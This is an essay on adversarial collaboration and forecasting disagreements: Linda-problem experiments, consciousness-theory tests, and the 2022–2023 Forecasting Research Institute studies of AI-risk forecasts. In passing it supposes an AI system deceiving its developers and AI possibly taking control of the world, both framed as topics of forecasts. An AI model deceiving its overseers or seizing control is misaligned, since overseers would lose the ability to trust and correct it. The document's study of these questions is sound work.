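In an adversarial collaboration, opponents agree on what would show who is right before they run a joint test. Members of a Delphi panel can read each other's reasons and still disagree about that. According to Quanta Magazine's *What a Contest of Consciousness Theories Really Proved* (2023), the psychologist Daniel Kahneman coined the term in the 1980s. He had come up with the approach while resolving a theoretical dispute with Anne Treisman, his wife and fellow psychologist. He wanted an alternative to the usual journal exchange of critique, reply and response to the reply.

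### The rules

Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman (2001), in *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?*, set out a protocol that Kahneman had drafted and that they revised after trying it themselves. Its main steps are:

1. The opponents ask a colleague they both trust to act as arbiter. The arbiter coordinates the work, settles disputes and collects the data.
2. They design a first study together. Each side names results that would change its mind at least somewhat, and says how it would interpret a result it does not expect. The arbiter records all this so that nobody can misremember it later.
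3. They accept in advance that the first study will be inconclusive. Each side may then propose another experiment, since people who dislike a result usually think of something the study should have done differently.
4. They publish one article. If they still disagree, each side writes its own discussion, at a length fixed beforehand.
5. The arbiter controls the data, and may publish with only one side if the other stops cooperating.

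They presented the method as new. The psychologist Edwin Locke then told them that he had used much the same method with two opponents, Gary Latham and Miriam Erez, in a 1988 study, as an *Erratum* (2001) acknowledges.

### The Linda experiments

The 2001 collaboration was about a famous error in judging probability. Kahneman and Amos Tversky had described a woman named Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate concerned with social justice. Most people thought she was more likely to be a bank teller active in the feminist movement than a bank teller. This can't be right, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Kahneman and Tversky thought people were judging how closely Linda resembled a typical member of each group.

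The error can also appear when people estimate numbers, such as how many of 100 women like Linda are bank tellers. When one group made that estimate and a separate group estimated how many were "bank tellers and active feminists," the second group's average was higher. Ralph Hertwig suspected that some people took the longer phrase to include anyone who was either, as in "we invited friends and colleagues." He predicted that a clearer phrase, "bank tellers and are active in the feminist movement," would remove the error. Kahneman predicted that it would not. Barbara Mellers was the arbiter.

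In the first experiment, each person estimated one of these numbers and a "filler," the number of high school teachers. The error appeared with the clearer phrase, as Kahneman had predicted, and also with "bank tellers who are feminists," where both men had expected it to disappear. Hertwig then proposed an experiment without fillers, and Kahneman proposed one with five fillers, in which people ranked all the categories before estimating. The table gives the average estimates out of 100.

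| | One filler | No filler (Hertwig's proposal) | Five fillers (Kahneman's proposal) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank tellers | 24.6 | 21.4 | 14.3 |
| Phrase with "and" | 39.9 | 30.4 | 26.4 |
| Phrase with "and are" | 40.2 | 21.8 | 22.8 |

Each follow-up experiment supported the person who had proposed it. Kahneman wrote that the first and third experiments conclusively rejected Hertwig's explanation. The second came as a complete surprise to him. He suggested that people think more analytically about the wording when they see only one item, admitted that he had come up with this after the fact, and proposed ways to test it. Hertwig replied that ambiguity explained the second experiment well. In the third, he argued, the fillers had lowered the estimate for bank tellers while hardly changing the one for "and are," so a researcher could make the error come and go by choosing the fillers. (The second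 experiment used students in Ohio and the third used students in California, so the fillers may not explain the whole difference.)

Hertwig accepted that ambiguity was only one cause of the error, and Kahneman accepted that people do not always judge by resemblance. But they said they still disagreed, and argued that a collaboration should be judged by whether it produces surprising results and new hypotheses to test.

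The collaboration had made the disagreement precise enough for outsiders to test, and twenty years later other researchers repeated the experiments. In *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias* (2021), Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues found the error again for Linda, but not for a second character, James. They found no support for Hertwig's explanation.

### The case for the method and its limits

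*Keep your enemies close* (Clark, Costello and colleagues, 2022) argues that behavioral scientists have too much freedom in choosing how to measure the things their theories describe. Registering a plan in advance stops researchers from changing the analysis after seeing the data, but they can still plan to use a measure that protects a favorite theory. An opponent who has to approve the measures can object to such a choice.

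Itay Yaron, a doctoral student at Tel Aviv University, surveyed more than 400 published experiments on consciousness. Quanta Magazine reports that one could largely predict which theory an experiment would support from its design alone.

The best source on what these collaborations are like is Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025), *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*. They contacted the 87 participants in 18 projects, and 29 people from 13 of the projects replied. Most rated their collaboration as better research than their other work, and nobody rated it worse. Serious personal conflict was rare, and 27 of the 29 said they would do it again, although nine of them would be choosy about the partner or the question.

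Tetlock and Clark are prominent advocates of the method, but they concede that collaborations take more effort at the start than ordinary projects, may slow research down, and suit only some people and some well-defined disputes. Everyone who answered the survey had finished a project or nearly finished one. The survey also relied on participants' own opinions of their work, and people who have spent years on a difficult project may be inclined to think it was worthwhile.

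### A contest between two theories of consciousness

The largest adversarial collaboration so far tested two theories of how the brain produces conscious experience. According to global neuronal workspace theory, information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it across a wide network, and the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, is an especially important part of that network. In integrated information theory (IIT), consciousness is a network's ability to influence itself, and proponents expect to find that network mainly at the back of the brain.

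Supporters of two theories of consciousness, global neuronal workspace and integrated information, met with neutral researchers in Seattle in 2018 to plan tests of the theories. Melloni, Mudrik and colleagues (2023) published the plan in *An adversarial collaboration protocol for testing contrasting predictions of global neuronal workspace* before the results became public. *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025), published in *Nature*, reports the results from 256 people. Participants looked at faces, objects, letters and letter-like symbols for 0.5 to 1.5 seconds. Some lay in brain scanners, some sat under sensors that detect the brain's magnetic fields, and 34 were epilepsy patients who already had electrodes in their brains. Both sides had agreed in advance on three predictions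 and on what would count as passing or failing.

| Question | IIT's prediction | Workspace theory's prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where does brain activity reveal what a person sees? | Mainly at the back, and adding the front does not help | At the front as well | Both areas revealed the type of image, but only the back reliably revealed which way it faced |
| What happens while an image stays in view? | The back stays active throughout | The front responds briefly when the image appears and again when it disappears | Some sites at the back stayed active, and the front responded only when the image appeared |
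| Which areas synchronize? | Areas at the back, for as long as the image lasts | The front and image-specific areas, briefly | The planned measure supported neither theory |

The most serious failure for workspace theory was the missing response when the image disappeared. In the planned analysis, none of the 655 electrodes in the prefrontal cortex showed the predicted responses to both the image's appearance and its disappearance. Weak instruments probably don't explain this, because the electrodes picked up strong responses when the same images appeared. For IIT, the most serious failure was the lack of lasting synchronization. This result is less secure, since only 12 electrodes were in the early visual areas that the prediction concerned, compared with 472 in the prefrontal cortex. IIT passed the test on duration, but the back of the brain did not keep a lasting record of which way a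 face was pointing, although people could see this the whole time.

Ferrante and colleagues declined to name a winning theory. They had tested each theory's prediction about where consciousness occurs in the brain, because nobody knows how to test the theories' mathematical or computational cores directly. They acknowledged that proponents could therefore revise the predicted location and keep the core.

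### Did the failed predictions change anyone's mind?

Kahneman advised the project's leaders and warned them that adversaries do not change their minds. When a result goes against them, he said, "their IQ leaps 15 points" as they find ways to explain it. At the public announcement in New York in June 2023, Melanie Boly, a supporter of IIT, said that the results corroborated the theory's overall claim. She suggested that limited sampling might explain the missing synchronization. Stanislas Dehaene, the main architect of workspace theory, joked that he had decided to follow Kahneman's advice. He later suggested that the participants' minds had wandered, so their experience of the image did not end when the image did.

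The 12 electrodes give Boly's explanation some support. IIT's proponents also made the small concession that they might have predicted the wrong frequency range. They objected that the final analysis used looser criteria for choosing electrodes than planned, but Ferrante and colleagues report that stricter criteria gave similar results. Dehaene's explanation is harder to test. If an experience can end at any time after the image disappears, researchers need another way to tell when it ends before they can look for the predicted response.

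Someone can reasonably still believe a theory after one of its predictions fails. Suppose a proponent gives a theory a 90 percent chance of being true and a skeptic gives it 20 percent. They agree that a negative result has a 30 percent chance if the theory is true, because the instruments might miss the signal, and a 90 percent chance if it is false. After a negative result, the proponent should drop to 75 percent and the skeptic to about 8 percent. Both would have responded correctly, but the gap between them would have narrowed only from 70 percentage points to about 67.

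Telling a reasonable defense from an excuse requires knowing how much each side had said it would change its mind. Under the 2001 protocol, people say which results would change their minds, but not by how much. Two newer collaborations have gone further in deciding beforehand how to weigh the evidence. Gibbons, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, set numerical thresholds in advance for tests of the same two theories in monkeys and mice. *Protocol for investigating the warping of spatial experience across the blind spot* (2026) describes an experiment in a collaboration that will compare theories using an agreed statistical method.

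### The dispute outside the collaboration

In September 2023, 124 scholars signed an open letter calling IIT pseudoscience, as Scientific American's *Prominent Consciousness Theory Is Slammed as Bogus Science* reported. Media coverage of the June results apparently prompted the letter, according to The Conversation's *Nobody knows how consciousness works*. Hakwan Lau, who supports a rival theory, helped write it. Lau had attended the 2018 planning meeting, but the group could not find a test that distinguished Lau's theory from workspace theory and left it for another collaboration.

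The critics said that the experiment had not tested IIT's fundamental claims. They expanded on this in a journal commentary, *What makes a theory of consciousness unscientific?* (IIT Concerned, Klincewicz et al., 2025), arguing that those claims are untestable even in principle. Giulio Tononi, who developed IIT, and several colleagues replied that the letter "had much fervor and little fact" (The New York Times, 2025).

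The critics had a point about a limitation of the test. Dehaene made the same point, and Ferrante and colleagues largely accept it, but the limitation applied to workspace theory too. The episode also shows that an agreement about what counts as evidence covers only the people who sign it. Consciousness researchers take more than 20 theories seriously, and *Methodological issues in consciousness research* (2025) argues that testing them a few at a time, over several years and at great cost, is not feasible.

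### How often collaborators change their minds

Nobody appears to have counted how many adversarial collaborations end in agreement, a changed mind or collapse. The closest evidence is the survey by Isch and colleagues, who asked participants whether they or their adversary had changed their beliefs. Of the 29 respondents, roughly ten (34 percent) reported a change, seven (24 percent) reported none and twelve (41 percent) gave a more complicated answer. Some respondents had worked on the same project, so these percentages are not shares of projects.

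When people reported a change, they said either that both sides had moved about equally or that the adversary had moved toward them. Nobody said the results fit the adversary's view better than their own, and five people complained that the adversary had not moved enough. Isch and colleagues knew of no collaboration in which one side had openly admitted thorough defeat. They found one project that broke down and whose members published separate papers, but other failures probably never became public.

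These answers may reflect bias, but they may also reflect the results. An arbiter of several collaborations told Isch and colleagues that no one had entirely changed their mind, but that no result had yet justified doing so. The arbiter added that both sides had usually exaggerated.

In at least one recent case, the two sides moved closer together after seeing the data. *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience* (Mellers, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) is a study of why people overestimate the percentage of minority faces in a display. The two sides disagreed about whether people overestimate even more when the faces belong to a group that is also a minority where they live. The researchers used large language models to extract each side's claims from the published debate, identify the main disagreements and draft experiments, which the human collaborators then refined.

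The experiments varied the ethnicity of the minority faces and the ethnic makeup of the participants' communities, which let the researchers separate the effect of being a minority in the display from the effect of being a minority in the community. People generally overestimated the minority's share, and did so more when the group was also a minority in their own community. After seeing these results, the two camps became closer in their confidence about the key hypotheses.

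The two camps probably converged more because of the question than because of the AI. Both accepted that an experiment could answer the question, and the result was clear. Mellers, Yuan and colleagues did not compare their method with a collaboration without AI, so they can't say whether the models helped. Both sides might find a list of disagreements fairer if an AI system drafted it instead of an opponent, but that hasn't been tested either.

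### When no experiment can settle the question

Some disputes offer no experiment to run. McQueen and Müller (2026), in *Theoretical adversarial collaboration*, propose a procedure for these, with one person as the advocate of a theory and another as its critic:

1. They identify the main points of dispute and agree on what kinds of argument would change their views.
2. The critic writes the strongest version of the theory and practices defending it, while the advocate checks it for mistakes.
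3. The critic develops objections, and the advocate checks that they do not rest on a misunderstanding.
4. The advocate answers using only ideas already in the published theory. They repeat the last two steps as often as necessary.
5. They finish when the critic concedes that a new and non-obvious argument meets an objection, or the advocate concedes that the theory needs revision or new ideas.

McQueen and Müller developed the procedure in two of their own projects, swapping roles for the second. In one, McQueen defended a proposal linking consciousness to quantum physics. They worked through a minimal example with a neutral mediator and found that the proposal's equations needed surprisingly many extra terms. A series of critiques and replies might not have produced this specific result.

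The second step directly trains people to understand their opponents, which few other forms of dissent do. But the procedure rewards new arguments even if they don't bring anyone closer to the truth. If the advocate easily answers every objection, the theory has done well, yet McQueen and Müller would count the collaboration as unsuccessful because it produced nothing new to publish. The procedure could improve the arguments on either side of a forecast of AI catastrophe, but it includes no step for converting them into a probability.

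### What a forecast for 2100 lacks

An adversarial collaboration is most likely to settle a dispute when a decisive test is feasible, both sides accept the same measures, and the partners act in good faith. The minority salience project seems to have met all three conditions. The consciousness project had willing partners, but it did not test the core of either theory, and the proponents argued afterward about electrodes and frequencies.

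People who disagree about AI risk in 2100 can find good-faith partners, and a neutral arbiter can help keep their discussion fair. Isch and colleagues' respondents advised choosing open-minded, respectful adversaries, but the most open-minded members of a camp may not hold its typical views, and their agreement might not persuade anyone else.

Both sides can agree on a definition of catastrophe and on how to score a forecast, but agreeing on what to measure in the meantime is much harder. One side may see an AI system that deceives its developers as a sign of catastrophe to come, while the other sees it as a fault that developers will fix.

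No experiment available today will show whether AI causes a catastrophe by 2100. Hertwig and Kahneman could test their disagreement by handing out another questionnaire, and the researchers who disagree about forecasting teams can score new forecasts once the events have happened. The participants in the 2023 collaboration on AI risk instead had to look for questions that would be answered sooner and that both sides would find informative.

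## The 2022 tournament on existential risk

A year before that collaboration, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a looser kind of debate, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Unlike adversarial collaborators, participants did not have to agree on tests in advance. From June to October 2022, superforecasters and domain experts forecast threats to humanity and tried to change each other's minds online. The institute put people from both groups on the same teams and paid them for accuracy and persuasion.

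### How the tournament worked

The 169 participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Some accounts reverse these numbers, but only this split fits both the number who finished and the dropout rates. *Deep Analysis*, an AI-generated comparison of two versions of the tournament paper, quotes the published version's count of 72 superforecasters and 39 experts who completed every stage. A comment under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* gives dropout rates of 19 percent for superforecasters and 51 percent for experts.

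The experts worked on AI, nuclear war, biological threats or climate change. More than 500 people had expressed interest, and analysts chose among them by their publications and work histories. Ezra Karger, one of the organizers, described the procedure to Rodriguez and Harris (2024), in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. It had four stages:

1. Participants gave their own forecasts in private, before seeing anyone else's.
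2. Superforecasters joined teams of superforecasters, and experts joined teams of experts. They discussed the questions and revised their forecasts.
3. The organizers merged superforecaster teams with expert teams, and the members argued and revised again.
4. Each team looked at other teams' forecasts, and its members could update one last time.

Participants explained their forecasts in writing at every stage, producing more than five million words in total. Everyone answered the questions about existential risk, and each person also received a random selection from 45 shorter-range questions about topics such as the cost of the largest AI training run.

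For the short-range questions, the institute set money aside to pay accuracy bonuses in 2024 and 2030. For the questions about existential risk, it used reciprocal scoring, in which participants gave their own unpaid forecast and then predicted, for payment, what the superforecasters and the experts would say. The medians the institute usually reports come from the unpaid forecasts.

Participants earned cash for persuasion when their teammates voted their comments and explanations the most useful. This gave them a reason to write clearly and helpfully, but nobody was paid directly for changing their own mind.

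### What the two groups forecast

The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years, as did the institute's 2026 survey. It defined extinction as a fall in the population to below 5,000, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, so there could still be a few survivors. The table shows the final median forecasts for 2100. In the rows for AI and nuclear war, the experts are specialists in that subject.

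| Event by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Catastrophe from AI | 12% | 2% |
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Extinction from AI | 3% | 0.38% |
| Extinction from nuclear war | 0.5% | 0.07% |
| Extinction from natural causes, such as an asteroid | 0.004% | about 0.004% |

The groups almost agreed about natural disasters, whose frequency can be estimated from a long historical record. Karger takes this as a sign that the experts were not simply more pessimistic in general or worse at handling very small probabilities. The groups' large disagreements were about events with no close precedent.

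The two groups disagreed much less about when advanced AI would arrive than about what it would do. The experts' median arrival date was 2046, and the superforecasters' was 2060. The experts gave a 25 percent chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15 percent in a single year before 2100, while the superforecasters gave 2 or 3 percent. In a survey after the tournament, the organizers asked superforecasters to assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI with broadly human-level abilities, would exist by 2070. Their median forecast of extinction from AI rose only from 0.38 to 1 percent. So even if superforecasters had been convinced that AI would advance quickly, most of them would still have been far less worried than the AI experts.

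The written arguments fit these numbers. People who worried about AI expected fast progress, thought it would be hard to give AI systems human values, and expected companies and governments to use risky systems anyway. The others thought that progress would slow, that researchers would solve more of the technical problems, or that regulation and collective restraint would keep dangerous systems out of use.

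Anyone who uses the forecasts has reason to care which group is right. Matt Clancy's *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) treats the tournament as the best source on the risk of biological catastrophe, and its estimate of whether faster science does more good than harm changes greatly depending on which group's forecasts it uses. Averaging the two groups' forecasts is not a safe solution because, as Karger warns, both could be too high or both too low.

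### How far the debate moved them

Karger and colleagues saw no material movement overall, but the medians for extinction from AI by 2100 did change:

| | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 6% | 3% |
| Superforecasters | 0.5% | 0.38% |
| Gap in percentage points | 5.5 | 2.6 |
| Experts' median divided by superforecasters' | 12 | 8 |

In the interview, Karger gave before-and-after figures for extinction but only final figures for catastrophe.

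The gap between the experts' and superforecasters' medians fell by half in percentage points and by a third as a ratio. All of the narrowing came from a drop in the experts' median. The superforecasters' median also fell, which moved it slightly further from the experts'.

It is also unclear whether argument caused the experts to change their forecasts. Karger suggests that news of the growing attention to AI safety may have reassured them. He puts little weight on the change, which is statistically significant by the usual test only if each forecast is independent, and the experts had spent months reading each other's reasoning.

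About half the experts left before the end, so dropout could also have produced part of the change if the two medians cover different people. Suppose five experts give 1, 3, 6, 10 and 20 percent. If the two most worried experts leave, the median falls from 6 to 3 percent, although nobody has changed their mind. Karger called dropout a big problem for measuring changes in belief, but thought that those who left would not have changed their views much anyway. This is hard to check without their later forecasts.

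In May 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, the institute asked a few participants whether they wanted to change their forecasts. Astral Codex Ten reports that most did not.

### Why so few people changed their minds

Karger and colleagues write that the lack of effect from four months of argument is easier to explain if participants were looking for evidence to confirm what they already thought than if they were carefully updating on every clue. People are especially likely to do this, they suggest, when they won't soon be embarrassed by a wrong forecast. As support, they report that the participants most worried about AI made unusually extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years, and that they overestimated how worried other people were.

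The first of these findings can be explained without bias. Two people can agree about how well AI will do on tests in 2024 and honestly disagree about what a far more capable system would do in 2070, so their forecasts would differ only at long range. The incentive problem also applies to both camps, since a skeptic who forecasts 0.1 percent for 2100 is as safe from embarrassment as a worried expert who forecasts 20 percent.

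The misjudgment of other people's forecasts is better evidence that something went wrong, because debate should improve people's understanding of their opponents. But it does not show that the worried participants were wrong about AI. The Forecasting Research Institute found that people who were better at predicting others' views gave lower estimates of every risk. Some of that pattern could arise without any skill, if everyone simply assumed that others think as they do. Someone who put extinction from AI at 1 percent would then be fairly close to both final medians, 0.38 and 3 percent, while someone at 20 percent would be far from both.

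The format probably also made participants less likely to change their minds. Unlike members of a Delphi panel, they were not necessarily anonymous after the first stage. In the journal paper, as quoted in *Deep Analysis*, the organizers say this choice "may have been a mistake," because people find it easier to change their minds in private and when they haven't already committed to a view in public. One participant remembers a team of about a dozen mostly anonymous usernames, so many people may have hidden their names anyway. But it can still be awkward to back down under a username that everyone on the team recognizes.

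Participants commenting on the institute's announcement described other obstacles. One spent about 90 minutes on a single early forecast about pandemics, often waited more than a week for replies, and had forgotten the details by the time the replies came. Another had never seen a comment thread produce the kind of learning that a good conversation does, and had wanted to set up calls. A third wondered whether team identity had made people stubborn. The order of the stages may have encouraged this, because people discussed the questions with their own group before they met the other group.

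Karger, who followed the discussions as they happened, saw that the quality of the arguments varied widely. In some exchanges, an expert cited the risk estimates in a book by the philosopher Toby Ord, and a superforecaster answered that one philosopher's opinion was not evidence. They made no progress because neither had given the other anything to check. In other exchanges, someone pointed out a fact that a teammate had missed, and the teammate revised the forecast.

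Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was more worried about AI than most, had one success of this second kind. A teammate doubted that an AI could ever understand cause and effect. McCluskey pointed to the work of Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who developed mathematical methods for reasoning about causes, and the teammate began to think the problem might be solvable. McCluskey suspected that the teammate had several more doubts that never came up. When a forecast rests on many doubts, resolving one of them can leave the forecast almost unchanged.

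### What the short-range questions showed

Experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate on the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. The Forecasting Research Institute found that the most and least accurate groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. Experts and superforecasters both did much better than educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

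Combining forecasts improved accuracy far more than choosing between experts and superforecasters. Taking the median improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, more than five times the largest difference between groups. Even so, there was only weak evidence that the median forecast was more accurate than assuming nothing would change, and no evidence that it was more accurate than assuming current trends would continue. Many questions were about rare events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly, which favored both assumptions.

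The AI questions went badly for everyone. The table shows the probability that each group had given to the progress that occurred.

| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of understanding long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
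| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Treated as forecasts of yes-or-no events, these figures give the experts an average Brier score of about 0.58 and the superforecasters about 0.82. Both are far worse than the 0.25 that a forecaster would get by always saying 50 percent.

Both groups also misjudged spending. The superforecasters' median forecast for the most expensive AI training run by 2024 was $35 million, and the experts' was about $65 million. By the summer of 2023, a leak had put the cost of training GPT-4 at $63 million.

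The climate technology forecasts erred in the opposite direction, with both groups expecting too much progress. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters had expected $4.50 and the experts $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 10,000 tons that year, against forecasts of 320,000 from superforecasters and 600,000 from experts. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both fields, which made them more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology. A general tendency to expect change would explain both results, so the AI questions alone are not strong evidence that the experts understood their subject better.

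However, superforecasters have continued to underestimate AI progress. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes a separate exercise by Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher, that ran from 2021 to 2023. AI experts and superforecasters both expected too little progress on benchmarks such as MATH. By the second year, the machine-learning researchers were better calibrated, but the superforecasters' predictions were still too low. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) reports a similar pattern over the 18 months to October 2026. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most, AI experts did somewhat better, and the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. These results, which span several years, are evidence against relying on superforecasters to predict the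 pace of AI.

In the tournament, forecasters' short-range accuracy was almost unrelated to their views on long-range risk. The results therefore do not show that people who worried more about AI catastrophe were better forecasters.

This result is weaker than it sounds. Karger had compared the third of participants most worried about AI with the third least worried and found that their short-range forecasts were very similar, so the outcomes could show little about which camp understood the world better. The accuracy scores also mixed AI with hydrogen prices and nuclear weapons, so someone who understood AI well could have scored poorly on another subject. Skill at short-range forecasting may still matter for long-range risk, but these 38 questions could not have shown it clearly.

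More of the tournament's questions will resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Experts gave this a 9 percent chance and superforecasters 1 percent, so it separates the groups better than many of the earlier questions did.

### What the tournament can show about dissent

The tournament had no comparison group without debate. Every expert and superforecaster went through the same four stages, so nobody knows how their forecasts would have changed if they had spent those months reading and thinking on their own. The institute also surveyed the public, but the respondents came from a different population and did not take part in the tournament.

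The tournament also cannot show whether debate made anyone more accurate. The obvious test is to compare forecasts on the resolved questions before and after discussion. But Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that too few people had given both early and late forecasts on the short-range questions to measure even whether their forecasts converged, and called this a flaw in the project. The 2025 accuracy results compare experts, superforecasters, the public and simple rules, but they don't compare participants' earlier forecasts with their later ones.

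The published gain from taking the median doesn't show whether discussion helped, because anyone can take the median of forecasts by people who have never met. Discussion might have made the tournament's medians more accurate by spreading information, or less accurate by spreading mistakes.

The best-supported finding is that disagreement mostly persisted, at least among people who argued in this way. The dissent was authentic, but participants could move on without answering objections, and no facilitator asked pairs of opponents what would change their minds. The result is evidence that open-ended online debate is unlikely to bring camps together, but it is much weaker evidence about procedures that require people to work through a specific disagreement.

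### Were these the right people, and did they pay attention?

McCluskey noticed no one with substantial machine learning expertise among the experts on the teams, although each participant saw only a small part of the tournament. McCluskey thought the experts knew more than pundits or politicians, but perhaps not much more. Another concern is that about 42 percent of the experts had attended a meetup for effective altruism, a movement in which many people worry about AI, compared with 9 percent of the superforecasters.

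Karger accepts that the experts were a convenience sample, were younger than most people would expect, and did not represent experts in general. It is unclear whether this selection raised or lowered the forecasts. The most worried specialists may have been too busy working on the risks to spend dozens of hours forecasting them, but three superforecasters told Karger that they would not take part because they thought the experts were wrong. The experts' median forecast was similar to those in earlier surveys, which makes a very unusual sample less likely. None of this answers McCluskey's point about the debate. If few participants understood machine learning in depth, superforecasters had little chance to hear the best technical case for or against worrying.

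The complaint about attention is more serious. The organizers asked each participant to concentrate on at least 15 questions and encouraged them to look at more. McCluskey would have preferred to spend the time on a few central disagreements, such as how suddenly AI might go from human to superhuman ability. Karger replies that critics can always say participants should have spent longer, and that experts and superforecasters engaged more here than in any earlier study of these risks. According to the institute's announcement, few minds changed even among the most active participants. That counts against laziness as an explanation for the result, but the most active people may have been the most committed to their views. Karger now thinks the organizers should have asked fewer questions and given the debates more structure.

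Even ideal participants may not know what they mean by a very small probability. In a separate survey, members of the public gave a median chance of 2 percent that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The institute then showed them the known odds of several rare events and asked again, and the median fell to one in 30 million. In a follow-up, several people picked the lowest odds on the list, perhaps to say that the risk was tiny.

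By the time of the interview, the institute had not tried this on experts or superforecasters. Their answers may be steadier than the public's, since many of the experts had settled views and superforecasters often work with probabilities. But the two groups' final forecasts of extinction from AI differed by a factor of only eight. If the way of asking shifted their answers by even a small fraction of how much it shifted the public's, part of the disagreement could come from how people translate a feeling of low risk into a number, which arguing about AI would not fix.

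Participants who gave high estimates of the risk from AI also tended to give high estimates for nuclear war and engineered diseases. Some of this may be sound reasoning, because AI could make the other dangers worse. It may also reflect a general belief that the world is fragile or resilient, and Karger could not tell the two explanations apart. If the forecasts depend on that general belief, a teammate's comment about AI benchmarks is unlikely to change them.

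After the tournament, the institute decided to survey about 100 experts for a study of nuclear risk instead of asking them to debate online for four months. It drew a different lesson for AI, and brought together a much smaller group to spend far longer on that one disagreement.

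## The 2023 adversarial collaboration on AI risk

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute paid 22 people who disagreed about AI to spend eight weeks working out why. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes the project and includes every participant's forecasts. The peer-reviewed version, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, appeared in *Risk Analysis* in 2025 with two new co-authors, according to Wharton's faculty page for Philip Eyrikson Tetlock.

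### Who took part and what they did

The organizers recruited 11 skeptics from the 2022 tournament. All had put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1 percent, and they stood out for their careful explanations and cooperative manner. Nine were superforecasters and two were domain experts. For the concerned side, the organizers wanted 11 people who would put the chance of an existential catastrophe above 10 percent. They began with names suggested by staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the study, then searched more widely for AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject. Three of the people they chose in fact put the chance at 10 percent or below.

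Most of the debate took place on a moderated online forum. Every two weeks, each participant also had a video call with someone from the other camp. The pair summarized each other's views and then looked for cruxes. The organizers moderated about 35 of these calls. Participants could be paid for up to ten hours a week. The median skeptic worked 80 hours in total, and the median concerned participant worked 31.

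This format addressed several complaints about the tournament, where replies took days and nobody pressed opponents on what would change their minds. Before the discussions, skeptics read Holden Karnofsky's essay series *Most Important Century* and other material that Open Philanthropy staff recommended, and most attended three question-and-answer sessions with AI risk experts. But the concerned participants had no comparable preparation on the skeptical case. The study is therefore a better test of whether unfamiliarity with the other side's arguments explains the skeptics' views than of whether it explains the concerned participants' views.

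### How far the forecasts moved

The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. This included extinction and any collapse that kept the population below one million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years.

| | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Concerned median | 25% | 20% |
| Skeptical median | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Gap in percentage points | 24.9 | 19.9 |
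| Concerned median divided by skeptical median | 250 | 167 |
| Gap in log-odds | 5.81 | 5.34 |

The odds of an event with probability p are p/(1 − p), and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that number. The gaps in the last row are

start: ln(0.25/0.75) − ln(0.001/0.999) = −1.099 + 6.907 = 5.808

end: ln(0.20/0.80) − ln(0.0012/0.9988) = −1.386 + 6.724 = 5.338.

The gap shrank by about a fifth in percentage points but only 8 percent in log-odds. Skeptics contributed almost none of the narrowing in percentage points but nearly two-fifths of it in log-odds. Percentage points matter more to someone deciding how much to spend on preventing a catastrophe, because the expected loss is proportional to the probability. Log-odds are better for measuring how much evidence separates the two sides.

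With 11 people in each camp, the median is one person's forecast. The concerned participant in the middle went from 25 to 20 percent. If that person had not changed their forecast, the median would still have been 25 percent, even though five others in the camp had also lowered theirs. The rise in the skeptics' median also depended on one person, who went from 0.10 to 0.12 percent. The skeptics' mean fell over the same period, from 0.54 to 0.46 percent, so it isn't clear that the skeptics as a group moved toward the concerned camp.

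### What changed people's minds

Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised theirs. Three of the six gave the response of governments and the public as a reason. GPT-4 had just come out, regulators were starting to react, and many leading figures in AI signed a public statement about the risk. One of these three participants gave the median forecast, and another cut theirs from 60 to 30 percent, partly because of this response. Together, the three account for 38 of the 55 percentage points in the camp's total decrease.

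The other reasons had more to do with the study. One participant had been comparing AI with the arrival of *Homo sapiens* and found evidence that other human species had fared less badly than the participant had thought. Another, who went from 65 to 55 percent, credited the forum discussions and short forecasting exercises. This is the clearest case of the project changing a concerned participant's forecast. That person had decided that AI might take control of the world without wiping people out, which did not count as an existential catastrophe, but had not become much more hopeful. The sixth participant gave no reason.

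Among the skeptics, five raised their forecasts, four lowered them, one corrected a typing error and one made no change. One of those who revised upward had started at 0.000001 percent. On a call, this skeptic brought up the chance that they would change their forecast in the next seven years and put it at about 50 percent, with any change almost certainly upward. They then realized that their current forecast must be too low. A coherent forecast equals the average of the forecasts a person expects to hold later, so it should already reflect any increase they expect. Discussion exposed this error, which could be corrected without new evidence about AI, and the skeptic eventually settled on 0.0001 percent.

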